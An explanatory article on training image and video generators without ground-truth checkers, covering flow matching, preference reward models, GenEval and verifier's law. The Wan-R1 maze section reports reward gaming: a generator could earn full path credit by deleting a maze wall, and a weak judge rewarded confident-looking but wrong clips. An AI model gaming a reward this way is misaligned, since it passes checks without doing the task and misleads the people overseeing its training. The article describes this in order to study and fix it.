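# How generative models improve where no ground-truth checker exists

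## How image and video generators are trained

An image generator is a computer model that takes a written description, called the prompt, and returns a matching picture. A video generator returns a short clip, now often with sound. Both improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, even though no program can settle whether a picture is good. Models for mathematics and programming can be trained with proof checkers and code tests, which mark an answer right or wrong, but training an image or video generator has to rely on somebody's opinion at some point.

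Developers first train the model to imitate existing pictures. At this stage, opinion affects the model mainly through the choice of pictures. Later, the model makes its own pictures, a judge (a person or another model) scores them, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well.

### Turning noise into a picture

The usual method of imitation goes by the name of flow matching. Two groups published it within weeks of each other: Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, and Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*. To a computer a picture is a long list of numbers. Call one such list, taken from the training collection, y. Then draw a second list of the same length at random and call it z; on a screen it would look like television static. Pick a time t between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

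x = (1 − t) · z + t · y

The mix x is pure static, z, at t = 0 and the picture, y, at t = 1. In between, it is the picture with varying amounts of noise. As t goes from 0 to 1, x moves in a straight line from z to y. Its velocity, the change in each number per unit of time, is constant at y − z.

The network receives x, t and the picture's caption c. It never receives y or z separately, and its task is to predict the velocity. Training lowers this loss:

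L = E ‖ v(x, t, c) − (y − z) ‖²

Here v(x, t, c) is the network's prediction, y − z is the true velocity, and the double bars with the small 2 mean "square each difference and add them up". E is the average over random draws of the time, the static and the captioned picture. After each batch of examples, an optimiser slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce L.

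For example, if a pixel's brightness is 0.8 in the photograph and −0.6 in the static, and t is 0.25, its brightness in the mix is 0.75 × (−0.6) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.25. The true velocity is 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 of the time adds 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05, which brings the pixel from −0.25 to 0.8. If the network predicted a velocity of 1.2, that pixel would add (1.4 − 1.2)² = 0.04 to the loss.

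When a user asks for a new picture, there is no y. The program sets x to fresh static, runs the network to get a velocity, moves x a little way in that direction, and runs the network again. If there are 20 steps, each moves x by a twentieth of the predicted velocity.

The generator takes many small steps because the network's prediction is an average. The lines joining many pairs of static and picture pass through the same x at the same time, heading in different directions. As Chen (2026) explains in *How Generative Models Generate*, squared error is lowest when the network predicts the mean of those directions. At t = 0 the static contains no information about y, so the best prediction points at the average of all pictures that share the caption. For "a dog", one full-length step would produce a brownish blur. After a small step, x fits some dogs slightly better than others, so the next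 average gives those dogs more weight, and the blur gradually resolves into one animal. The path at generation time therefore bends even though the training lines are straight, as *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) also notes. A bending path takes more computation because every small step requires a full run of a very large network. Liu and colleagues showed that a perfectly straight path would need only one step.

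Flow matching grew out of diffusion models, which add noise to a picture by a fixed schedule and learn to predict the noise. Lipman and colleagues showed that the paths used in diffusion are special cases of a more general family, and many people still call both kinds of model "diffusion models". In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also survey autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece as a chatbot builds a sentence, and hybrids in which an autoregressive part plans the picture and a diffusion part renders it. They can only speculate about the design of the strongest commercial systems, whose makers disclose little. A judge can compare two finished pictures without knowing which method produced them.

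Two more components turn this recipe into a usable product. The first is a compressor. With it, the lists y and z usually hold a shorter code instead of raw pixels, and a decoder turns that code back into pixels at the end. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a generator that shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 each before the main network receives any input.

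The other component reads the prompt, and in recent systems it is often a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text as output. It converts an image into a series of vectors of the kind a language model uses for words, then processes the image and words together. It can describe a photograph, count the people in it, or determine whether a caption fits it. In Qwen-Image-2.0, a frozen vision-language model turns the prompt into the numbers c that steer the network. Developers also use models of this type to write training captions and, later on, as judges.

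### What the loss rewards

Lipman and colleagues proved that if L reached its ideal minimum, the model would generate pictures with the same distribution as the training data. It would therefore produce crooked horizons, red eyes and dull snapshots about as often as they appear in that data. L has no term for beauty, so a gorgeous photograph and a bad one count the same in training.

The network learns to follow prompts only through c. If captions say "a street" when the pictures also show parked cars, the network learns to add cars unasked, as often as they appear in pictures with that caption. If captions rarely mention counts or positions, it gets little practice in following them. Much of the work of pre-training is therefore caption writing. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) describes how Kandinsky Lab ran its whole collection of images and clips through a captioning model, in Russian and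 English, and then had another model rewrite each caption at four levels of detail. This presumably helps the network follow prompts much better, but it is still trained to produce what usually goes with the words, which may not be what the user wanted.

The squared error also gives every number in the list equal weight. A sixth finger covers a tiny part of the picture, so it adds little to the error, although a viewer notices it at once. Kandinsky Lab addressed one case of this problem in fine-tuning by adding a loss restricted to the face, so that lip movements would count for more.

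Developers also describe this gap. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* that the supervised objective does not directly capture preferences such as "compositional harmony, texture, prompt faithfulness, and stylistic coherence". In *Video Generation Models*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) also blame the data, writing that large web collections are noisy and rarely reflect consistent human taste or fine-grained physical constraints.

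Taste still affects pre-training through the choice of data, even though the loss does not measure beauty. The Qwen team filters its higher-resolution images with an aesthetic score, and Kandinsky Lab selected images and clips with models that rate technical and aesthetic quality.

### The stages in order

Training starts with pre-training on captioned images or clips. Everything after that first large run is post-training, which usually consists of fine-tuning on selected examples, reinforcement learning, and distillation. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Swift-Image, a deliberately small image model built to see how much careful training could achieve on a limited budget. The table gives the figures for Swift-Image and the two systems already introduced. A training step here is one update of the weights.

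| Stage | Qwen-Image-2.0 (images) | Swift-Image (images) | Kandinsky 6.0 Video (clips with sound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 700,000 steps at low resolution, then 250,000 at up to 2,048 pixels | 500,000 steps at low resolution, then 200,000 at up to 1,024 pixels | 50 million images, 20 million clips, 40 million audio tracks, 7 million clips with matching sound |
| Fine-tuning | About 10,000 steps on hand-curated images | 10,000 steps on human-verified images | 4,663 scenes for visual quality, then 7,686 for matching sound to picture |
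| Reinforcement learning | Five reward models | Several specialist models, merged afterwards | 2,984 clips supply the prompts; eight scores |
| Distillation | From 40 generation steps to 4 | A few-step version | To 10 runs of the network |

**Pre-training** supplies nearly all of the model's knowledge, such as what a heron looks like, how shadows fall and which letters make up a word. It begins with small images, which take less compute and are enough for the model to learn the broad layout of the visual world, then moves to larger ones for the detail. Kandinsky Lab started with the video part of its previous model and trained a new audio part to go with it.

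**Fine-tuning** typically keeps the same loss but uses different examples, and far fewer of them. *SeFi-Image* (2026), which describes another image model, reports 430 million images in the 768-pixel part of pre-training, 9 million in a second round and 650,000 in fine-tuning. For Qwen-Image-2.0, fine-tuning makes up about one per cent of the steps before reinforcement learning. Such a short run cannot teach the model much about the world, and the Qwen team lowers the learning rate (the size of each update) partly to avoid damaging what the model has already learned. Fine-tuning is meant to make the model produce the better part of its existing range more often.

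With no checker to consult, people make the selections, at least at the end. At Kandinsky Lab, technical screeners and then cinematography experts reviewed the candidate scenes. The team also stopped the first round of fine-tuning at 7,000 steps because that version's clips looked best to them. After that, the model began to overfit, copying the small training set too closely.

Fine-tuning is still imitation. It needs pictures at least as good as the ones the developers want, and because those pictures come from elsewhere, the model's own typical mistakes never appear in training to be corrected.

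**Reinforcement learning** addresses those mistakes directly by scoring the model's own outputs. It normally comes after fine-tuning because, as *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) explains, fine-tuning produces a stable model that already follows instructions, which makes reinforcement learning more effective and reliable. If all the model's outputs were very poor, a judge would have little basis for preferring one over another.

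**Distillation** trains one model to reproduce what another does. The usual aim here is speed. The student learns to reach in a few steps the result that takes its teacher dozens. For a generator with millions of users, going from 40 runs of the network to 4 is a large saving. Each run costs far more for video, so the saving can determine whether anyone can afford the product. Distillation can also merge several specialist models into one, as Hu and colleagues did. The order of the last stages is customary but not fixed. *SeFi-Image*, for instance, describes distilling the fine-tuned model directly.

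### Sampling, scoring, adjusting

In reinforcement learning, the generator receives a prompt and produces a group of pictures for it, each starting from different random noise. A judge scores every picture. An update then changes the generator's weights slightly, so that pictures that scored better than the rest of their group become more likely and the others less likely. The process repeats with the next prompt and the updated generator.

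Suppose four pictures of "a red bicycle against a blue door" score 3.1, 3.4, 4.0 and 2.7. The group's mean is 3.3, so the differences are −0.2, +0.1, +0.7 and −0.6. Training pushes the model hardest towards the third picture and away from the fourth, while the second has little effect. Some prompts are harder than others, and subtracting the mean keeps training from rewarding a picture just because its prompt was easy.

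Kandinsky Lab's version generates ten clips per prompt for its larger model. It scores each clip on eight criteria, including visual quality, speech and whether the lips match the words, and combines the scores into one signal for the picture and one for the sound. It updates only a small set of added weights, 0.69% of the model's total. A penalty term limits how far the model moves from the fine-tuned version, and Xu and colleagues describe a similar penalty. Update methods differ a good deal because the probability of a given picture is hard to compute for a flow-matching generator.

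This loop only needs a judge that can tell a better picture of a red bicycle from a worse one, so nobody has to supply an ideal picture as a target. In principle, the generator can therefore learn to produce pictures that score higher than any in its training collection. However, all the information about what "better" means has to come through the score.

A ground-truth checker can score a mathematical proof, but a picture's score mostly comes from another model, often a vision-language model that developers have trained further on human judgments. For these judgments, people either rate one picture on a scale, say from 1 to 5, or choose between two pictures made for the same prompt.

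Choices between two pictures contain no numbers, so they need converting. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it in two equivalent forms. In one, every item i has a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is i's share of the two strengths together:

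P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

In the other, each item has a score r that may be any number, positive or negative, with p = eʳ. Dividing through leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

If two pictures have Bradley–Terry scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the first has a 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 69% chance of winning the comparison. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Because only the difference matters, scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%. A Bradley–Terry score therefore measures a picture only relative to others on the same scale, not how good it is in absolute terms.

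In practice, developers start with the recorded choices and use the formula to find the scores that make those choices as probable as possible. The loss for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. If a person picks the favourite in the example, the loss is 0.37. If the person picks the other item, the loss is 1.17, and the fitting procedure moves the two scores closer together. A single upset does not ruin the fit, because the formula already gives the weaker item a 31% chance of winning.

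## What a ground-truth checker is, and which parts of a picture can be checked

A ground-truth checker is a procedure that determines whether an output is correct without relying on anyone's opinion. For a computer program, the checker can be a set of unit tests, which run the program and compare its results with known answers. A training score that such a checker computes is called a verifiable reward. A Bradley–Terry score, by contrast, summarizes what people chose, and the formula works even if they chose incorrectly or there was no correct choice.

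### What a proof checker settles

Computer-checked proof is the clearest case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI, and is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that breaks an argument into steps so small that a program called a kernel can test each one against fixed logical rules. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written kernels had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and no other unproved assumption. These checks did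 not require anyone to follow the argument or find it convincing.

People still had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians intended, because a kernel checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a faulty statement. An obvious two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that no natural numbers solve aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false and can't be proved, even though it compiles.

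Kernels are software too, so they can have bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes how Lean's developers added four more kernels after AI agents proved very effective at finding vulnerabilities in the software. Somebody can find and fix a bug like that, but people may disagree about whether a picture is good without anyone having made a mistake.

Proxy measurements, human verdicts and preference rewards can all be mistaken for ground truth. A proxy measurement is a number that tends to go along with quality, such as a picture's sharpness. A human verdict is an opinion, and the average of a thousand verdicts is more stable but still an opinion. A preference reward is the score from a model that imitates human verdicts. It is the easiest to mistake for a checker because it comes from a program, can be the same every time, and requires no human judge, but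 it can also repeat the same error every time.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, connects checking with progress in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve: a sudoku takes a while to fill in and moments to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

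- everyone agrees on what good solutions are
- checking one takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result tracks the solution's quality closely
- solutions to the same problem are easy to rank, not just pass or fail

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar claim. *The verifiability gradient* quotes him as saying that ordinary software "easily automates what you can specify", while software that learns automates what you can verify. He calls a task verifiable if the model can start again after each attempt, each attempt takes few resources, and an automatic process can score the attempts.

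Karpathy and Wei both use "verify" more loosely than it is used in proof checking. Karpathy asks for an automatic score, which need not be a true one. Wei asks for agreement, which is weaker than truth, and for a measurement that is fast, scalable, accurate and graded. A preference reward for pictures is fast, runs on thousands of pictures at once and ranks them, but it falls short on agreement and accuracy. Verifier's law treats verifiability as a matter of degree, and pictures fall somewhere in the middle, so the progress of image models is less of a counterexample to the law than it first appears.

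Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says it would be hard for benchmarks without the first four properties to become popular. If so, the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks, and we can't infer much from it about how fast AI would have improved at them.

### Spelling, counting and position

Part of what a user asks for does have a right answer. If the prompt asks for a sign that says "BAKERY", the sign either says it or doesn't. A program can compare two strings of letters exactly, but first a model has to read the letters in the picture, which is known as optical character recognition (OCR). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained an image generator with this reward:

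r = max(1 − Nₑ / N, 0)

N is the number of characters in the requested text. Nₑ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the text in the picture into the requested text. A sign with "BAKRY" instead of "BAKERY" is missing one letter, so it scores 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83.

Researchers usually check counts and positions with an object detector, a model that finds objects in an image and draws a box around each. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a test built from 553 short prompts, which ask for things like a certain number of one object or one object to the left of another. Its program counts the boxes, and for "left of" it compares the centres of two boxes. For colour, it crops the picture to the object, greys out the background and has a second model choose among 11 colour names. A picture passes only if every element the prompt asks for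 is right.

GenEval does exact arithmetic on a detector's estimates of what is in the image. Ghosh and colleagues collected human judgments of 1,200 images, and GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time, so people can disagree even on these simple questions when the objects are malformed or overlap. On the images where all the annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. It had trouble with overlapping objects of the same kind and with clip art. A GenEval score is therefore a proxy for something that usually has a true answer. Liu and colleagues call such scores verifiable rewards, which is fair as long as the detector or the OCR model reads the image correctly.

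In 2025, Flow-GRPO used these scores as rewards to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image generator, with reinforcement learning. For counting, the reward fell in proportion to the error, so a picture with three giraffes instead of four received 0.75. The model's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, and its score on the position category rose from 24% to 99%. In a separate run, text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. The training included a penalty for moving far from the original model, because the pictures got worse without it.

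Training also improved the generator on kinds and numbers of objects it had not practised, so it had not simply memorised its exercises. After practising on 60 kinds of object, it scored 90% on 20 other kinds, up from 64% before training. After practising with two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. Although this was a real gain, the near-perfect counting did not extend far beyond the numbers in training.

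*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025. For the same starting model as Flow-GRPO, the best GenEval result in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is 97%, reached after 3,800 training steps compared with Flow-GRPO's 5,600. Another method reached 95% on text.

By then the detector had become the weak part of GenEval. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, call this problem benchmark drift, in which a fixed judge becomes less accurate as generators change. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for following prompts more closely, reports that GPT-5.5 checked 227 of its pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. Those judgments also come from a model, but if they are even roughly right, most of the remaining "errors" were the detector's. *UniEvo-VL*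 (2026) describes the replacement test, GenEval 2, as having 800 prompts at eight levels of complexity.

Models still fail many checkable prompts, though. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 much harder ones, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The best image model tested, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement on only 23.9% of the tasks it was scored on. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the picture, reached 40.5%, but its pictures were less attractive. Part of the difficulty is working out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, the score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, and from 6.5% to 55.8% on prompts that need a calculation.

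The scoring in GenOlympiad also shows how to build a checker from unreliable parts. A vision-language model often gives the wrong answer to "are there eight blue caps?", so Hu and colleagues have models draw a box around each cap and check each box, and then a script counts them. If the boxes still look wrong after several attempts, they leave the task out of the score.

### A maze in a video

A maze allows a more direct comparison of checking with judging. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a video generator a picture of a maze and had it produce a clip of an object, such as a coloured ball, travelling to the goal. One program tracks the object from frame to frame, and another compares its path with the best route, which is known in advance.

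The team started from a model fine-tuned on correct examples, then applied reinforcement learning with different scores. One came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, which received the rules and judged whether the video solved the maze. Another was the exact path check, which gives nothing for a path with any wrong step. The last added partial credit for the steps before the first mistake. These are the results on regular, grid-shaped mazes:

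| Training score | Whole path correct | Reached the goal | Average share of path correct before a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
| Vision-language model as judge | 11.1% | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| Exact path check | 58.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Path check with partial credit | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

Training on the judge's scores left the generator worse than no reinforcement learning. Training on the exact check nearly doubled the share of perfect paths but did not make the ball reach the goal more often, so the model learned to take the best route more often. The difference between the last two rows is too small to mean much. The percentages are consistent with 72 test mazes, in which case the difference would be two mazes.

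The judge passed wrong solutions because it scored them on appearance. Wan-R1 reports that it gave high scores when the ball was clearly visible, the maze was recognisable and the motion was smooth and seemed to head for the goal. In one example it gave a perfect 1.0 to a visibly glitchy video and described it as having "no glitches, noise, or artifacts". Among ordinary videos, confident motion may well be a fair sign of a correct path. It becomes unreliable under reinforcement learning, which makes whatever scores highly more common, because confident motion is easier to produce than a correct path. This was a single small judge, and a stronger one, or one that had to trace the path step by step, might have done much better.

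The exact check also had a gap, because a generator could get a full score for the path by removing a wall halfway through the clip. The team therefore added a term that compares the maze in later frames with the first frame. Checking raised the share of perfect solutions on 3D mazes from 65.3% to 94.4%, but on mazes with curved paths the share fell from 56.9% to 47.9%.

### Beauty and real photographs

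Beauty has no ground truth to check against. One popular score, the LAION aesthetic predictor, comes from a small network on top of CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. *ReNO* (2024) points out that the predictor never receives the prompt, so a picture of a sunset gets the same score whether the user asked for a sunset or a wiring diagram. Adding the prompt would fix that example, but the score would still only imitate people's ratings.

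People's preferences are also facts, so a preference model's predictions can be checked against recorded choices. But those choices are ground truth about the people who made them, not about the quality of the pictures. If 60% of people prefer the first of two pictures, a model that predicts 60% is correct, and the 40% who prefer the second have not made a mistake.

Real photographs seem a better candidate for ground truth, since what a heron looks like in a photograph doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers have long used them as a standard through the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network converts each image in a large generated set and a large real set into a list of features, and FID compares the averages and spreads of those features between the two sets. Ghosh and colleagues describe FID as a rough guide to how realistic images are, and note that it ignores the prompt.

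FID compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. It can show that a generator's pictures are too smooth overall or less varied than real ones, but it can't measure whether one particular picture is good. Like the flow-matching loss, it rewards matching the whole collection, including its bad photographs.

A real recording can serve as the standard for a single output when the task calls for one particular result. The Wan-R1 team also trained their generator to show a robot's route to a named target, and scored each clip by its frame-by-frame similarity to a video from a real robot that a person had steered there. Errors in the implied route fell by roughly half compared with the original model. However, a clip showing an equally good route around the other side of a table would probably have scored lower.

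## Learned preference rewards: turning human choices into a score

Most requests have no reference recording to compare with, so developers usually train a preference reward to stand in for human judges. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people could supply in time. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the generator made 1,152 pictures for each of 150 updates, about 173,000 in all.

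### Collecting the choices

The work starts with prompts, preferably ones that real users typed. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 varied prompts from a public collection, each with four to nine pictures. Hired annotators rated every picture for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the set from best to worst. Ranking collects choices efficiently because a ranking of nine pictures contains 36 pairs. Two months of work produced 136,892 usable pairs.

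For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app instead. A user typed a prompt, received two pictures, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one. Because users wrote their own prompts, they knew what they had in mind, which a hired annotator can only guess. But anyone could join, so the team required a login, banned people who judged implausibly fast, and capped each person's votes.

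Filtering matters because one person's choice is a noisy signal. In the ImageReward data, a single annotator agreed with the researchers on 65.3% of pairs, while the annotators' majority choice agreed with them on 73.4%. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) accepted only annotators who matched professional artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and the team trained only on pairs where its confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This removes many mistakes but also pairs on which people do differ, so the model learns mostly from clear cases.

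### From choices to a number

The Bradley–Terry formula can find a score for every item in a fixed set, but a reward model also has to score pictures that nobody has voted on. A network therefore computes the score from the prompt and the picture. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain's team trained on votes from its app, is a fine-tuned copy of CLIP. It turns the prompt and the picture into two lists of numbers, multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and scales the sum by a learned constant.

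Suppose the prompt is "a heron at dawn". The network gives picture A a score of 0.5 and picture B a score of 1.0, but the annotator chose A. According to the formula, the probability of that choice was

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.38

and the loss is −ln 0.38 ≈ 0.97. The derivative of the loss gives the direction of the correction: raise A's score and lower B's, each with a strength of 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If the update moves both scores by 0.3, A has 0.8 and B has 0.7. The probability rises to 0.52 and the loss falls to 0.64. Had A already led by 3 points, the strength would have been only 0.05, so training concentrates on the choices that the network predicts badly.

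The optimiser can change the two scores only by changing the network's weights, which changes the scores of other pictures too. If people keep choosing the sharper heron, sharp pictures of other things will probably score higher as well. This generalisation makes the score useful on new pictures, but it also means the model can learn a pattern that doesn't always apply.

Training must also account for ties. PickScore counts a tie as a 50–50 choice, so its loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. VideoReward, the video reward model from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), treats a tie as a third possible outcome. With the paper's settings, two clips with equal scores have a two-thirds chance of tying, and each has a one-sixth chance of winning. The ordinary formula had often given tied clips clearly different scores.

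The finished scores are still relative, so only the differences between them are meaningful. On one set of 12,000 prompts, HPSv3, the reward model from Ma's team, gave the generator Kolors an average of 10.55 and the older Stable Diffusion 2.0 an average of −0.24.

### How well the scores agree with people

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, three of the best-known reward models for images, date from 2023. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes HPSv2, another fine-tuned CLIP. HPSv3 followed in 2025 and uses a vision-language model with seven billion weights. Ma and colleagues tested all four models on four collections of human choices. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the picture people preferred.

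| Reward model | Built on | Human choices in its dataset | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPSv2 test | HPSv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP, an image-and-text model | 136,892 | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

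Numbers in different columns are not comparable, because some collections have harder pairs or less consistent annotators. The numbers in the first column barely change in two years, probably because human annotators disagree. Two of ImageReward's annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, so a model at 65% or 67% already does about as well as another annotator would.

PickScore predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts, and Kirstain and colleagues called this performance superhuman. The test had only 500 examples, so the 2.5-point gap could easily be chance. The experts were also friends and colleagues of the team, and they did not know what the user had wanted from the prompt. The result does make it plausible that PickScore predicts a stranger's choice about as well as another person can.

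A judge that is wrong on a third of pairs can still rank generators well. ImageReward's average scores put six generators in the same order as people did, because random errors largely cancel over 1,000 pictures per generator, although errors in a consistent direction do not. When Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 generators, most of them newer, ImageReward's rank correlation with people was 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), while HPSv3's was 0.94.

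### Larger judges and more votes

HPSv3 had new data, a larger network and a new loss, so its lead could have come from any of them. Ma and colleagues tested the network and the loss separately. With the same training data, their seven-billion-weight model reached 76.9% on the HPSv3 test, compared with 66.3% for a two-billion-weight version and 63.5% for CLIP. The new loss trains the network to predict both an average and a spread for each score, where the spread represents how uncertain the score is. The new loss added only 0.6 points on the HPSv3 test and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic's. Most of the measured gain therefore came from starting with a stronger vision-language model, which had already learned a lot about pictures before training on human votes.

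Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, tested whether a larger judge produces a better generator. They trained judges with 1 billion to 26 billion weights and used each in reinforcement learning on Seedream 3.0, an image generator from ByteDance. Human evaluators scored how well the pictures matched the prompt, out of 100. The score was 74.1 before this training, 74.9 after training with the smallest judge, and 84.8 with the largest. Judge size mattered less for FLUX.1-dev, another generator, which scored 70.7 with the smallest judge and 73.6 with the largest.

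A judge's accuracy on held-out choices from its own dataset poorly predicted its value in training. The four-billion-parameter judge was less accurate on this test than the two-billion-parameter one, at 65.4% against 69.4%. Yet Seedream scored 79.5 when trained with the larger judge, four points higher than with the smaller one. Accuracy on choices from other datasets predicted the training results better. This makes sense because reinforcement learning soon produces pictures unlike the ones people voted on.

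Ban and colleagues tested the effect of using more data. Most of them work at Arena, whose public site shows visitors two pictures from unnamed generators for the same prompt and asks for a vote. They trained a reward model on more than five million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from over 100 generators. A first filter removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. The reward model is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion weights, plus a single layer that turns its internal summary of the prompt and picture into a Bradley–Terry score. During training, the team slightly altered each picture's brightness, contrast and colour and added faint noise so that the score would depend less on these details.

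HPSv3 collected up to 19 paid opinions on each pair, whereas Arena relies on a large total number of votes. Both approaches can work, because a network trained on millions of single votes also averages out much of their noise.

The team saved copies of the reward model at several points in its training and used each copy to train FLUX.2-dev, an openly available image generator. The reward model's score was one of three used to train the generator. The table gives each trained generator's win rate against the original on 1,000 prompts.

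| Human choices behind the reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 0.537 |
| About 100,000 | 0.607 |
| About 500,000 | 0.611 |
| About 5.6 million | 0.642 |

Using 560 times as many votes added only about ten points. The first gain is too large to attribute to chance. The last is less certain, because each figure is based on 1,000 prompts and could be off by about three points either way, and the team did each training run only once.

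The model Gemini 3.5 Flash judged these wins, and another judge might have produced a different curve. When Ban and colleagues replaced their Arena reward model with PickScore and kept the rest of the recipe, Gemini gave the resulting generator a win rate of 0.581, compared with 0.642 for the original. GPT-5.4 reversed the order, with 0.611 for PickScore and 0.561 for the Arena model. Training on the votes clearly improves a generator, but these comparisons can't show how much better the Arena model is than PickScore, which dates from 2023.

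### Absolute scores or comparisons

Developers disagree about whether to ask people for choices. Xu and colleagues on the Qwen team trained one reward model on choices between two pictures and another on scores from 1 to 5, then used each in reinforcement learning. They judged that the model trained on scores led to finer texture and fewer artefacts, and adopted that format for all their reward models based on vision-language models. They preferred scores because a choice records only which picture is better, not how good either one is. Two dreadful pictures can therefore produce the same vote as two superb ones.

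Their judge assigns a probability to each possible score, and the reward is the average of the scores weighted by those probabilities. If it gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the reward is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. The reward can therefore differ between two pictures that would both round to 4.

In VideoReward, by contrast, a model trained on comparisons between clips predicted people's choices better than one trained on scores, at every amount of data tried. The same annotators had scored each clip from 1 to 5 and compared clips in pairs, so Liu and colleagues could train on either kind of label. They argue that comparisons capture finer distinctions, since annotators who gave two clips the same score could often still say which was better.

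Wu and colleagues also favour comparisons. Their judge compares each new picture with a strong earlier output for the same prompt and answers whether the new one is better. The reward is the probability it gives to "yes". Adding the earlier picture raised the prompt-match score after training from 71.6 to 73.0 for FLUX.1-dev and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Seedream 3.0. These gains are small next to those from training with a judge that saw only the new picture, which raised the scores from 67.0 to 71.6 and from 74.1 to 81.0.

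| Experiment | Labels from people | What the judge receives | Measure of success | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, images | Scores or choices, in separate datasets | One picture | Look of sample pictures after training | Scores |
| VideoReward, clips | Scores and choices from the same annotators | One clip | Accuracy at predicting choices | Choices |
| RewardDance, images | Choices | One picture or two | Human check of prompt match after training | Two pictures |

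The three results are compatible. RewardDance concerns how to question the judge, and its one-picture versions also learned from choices. The other two experiments address the same question, but each has a weakness. One tests how well models predict choices, which favors a model trained on choices, and better prediction need not make a better generator, as RewardDance's judges showed. In the other, the Qwen team examined the generator's output but published a few sample pictures instead of a count of human verdicts.

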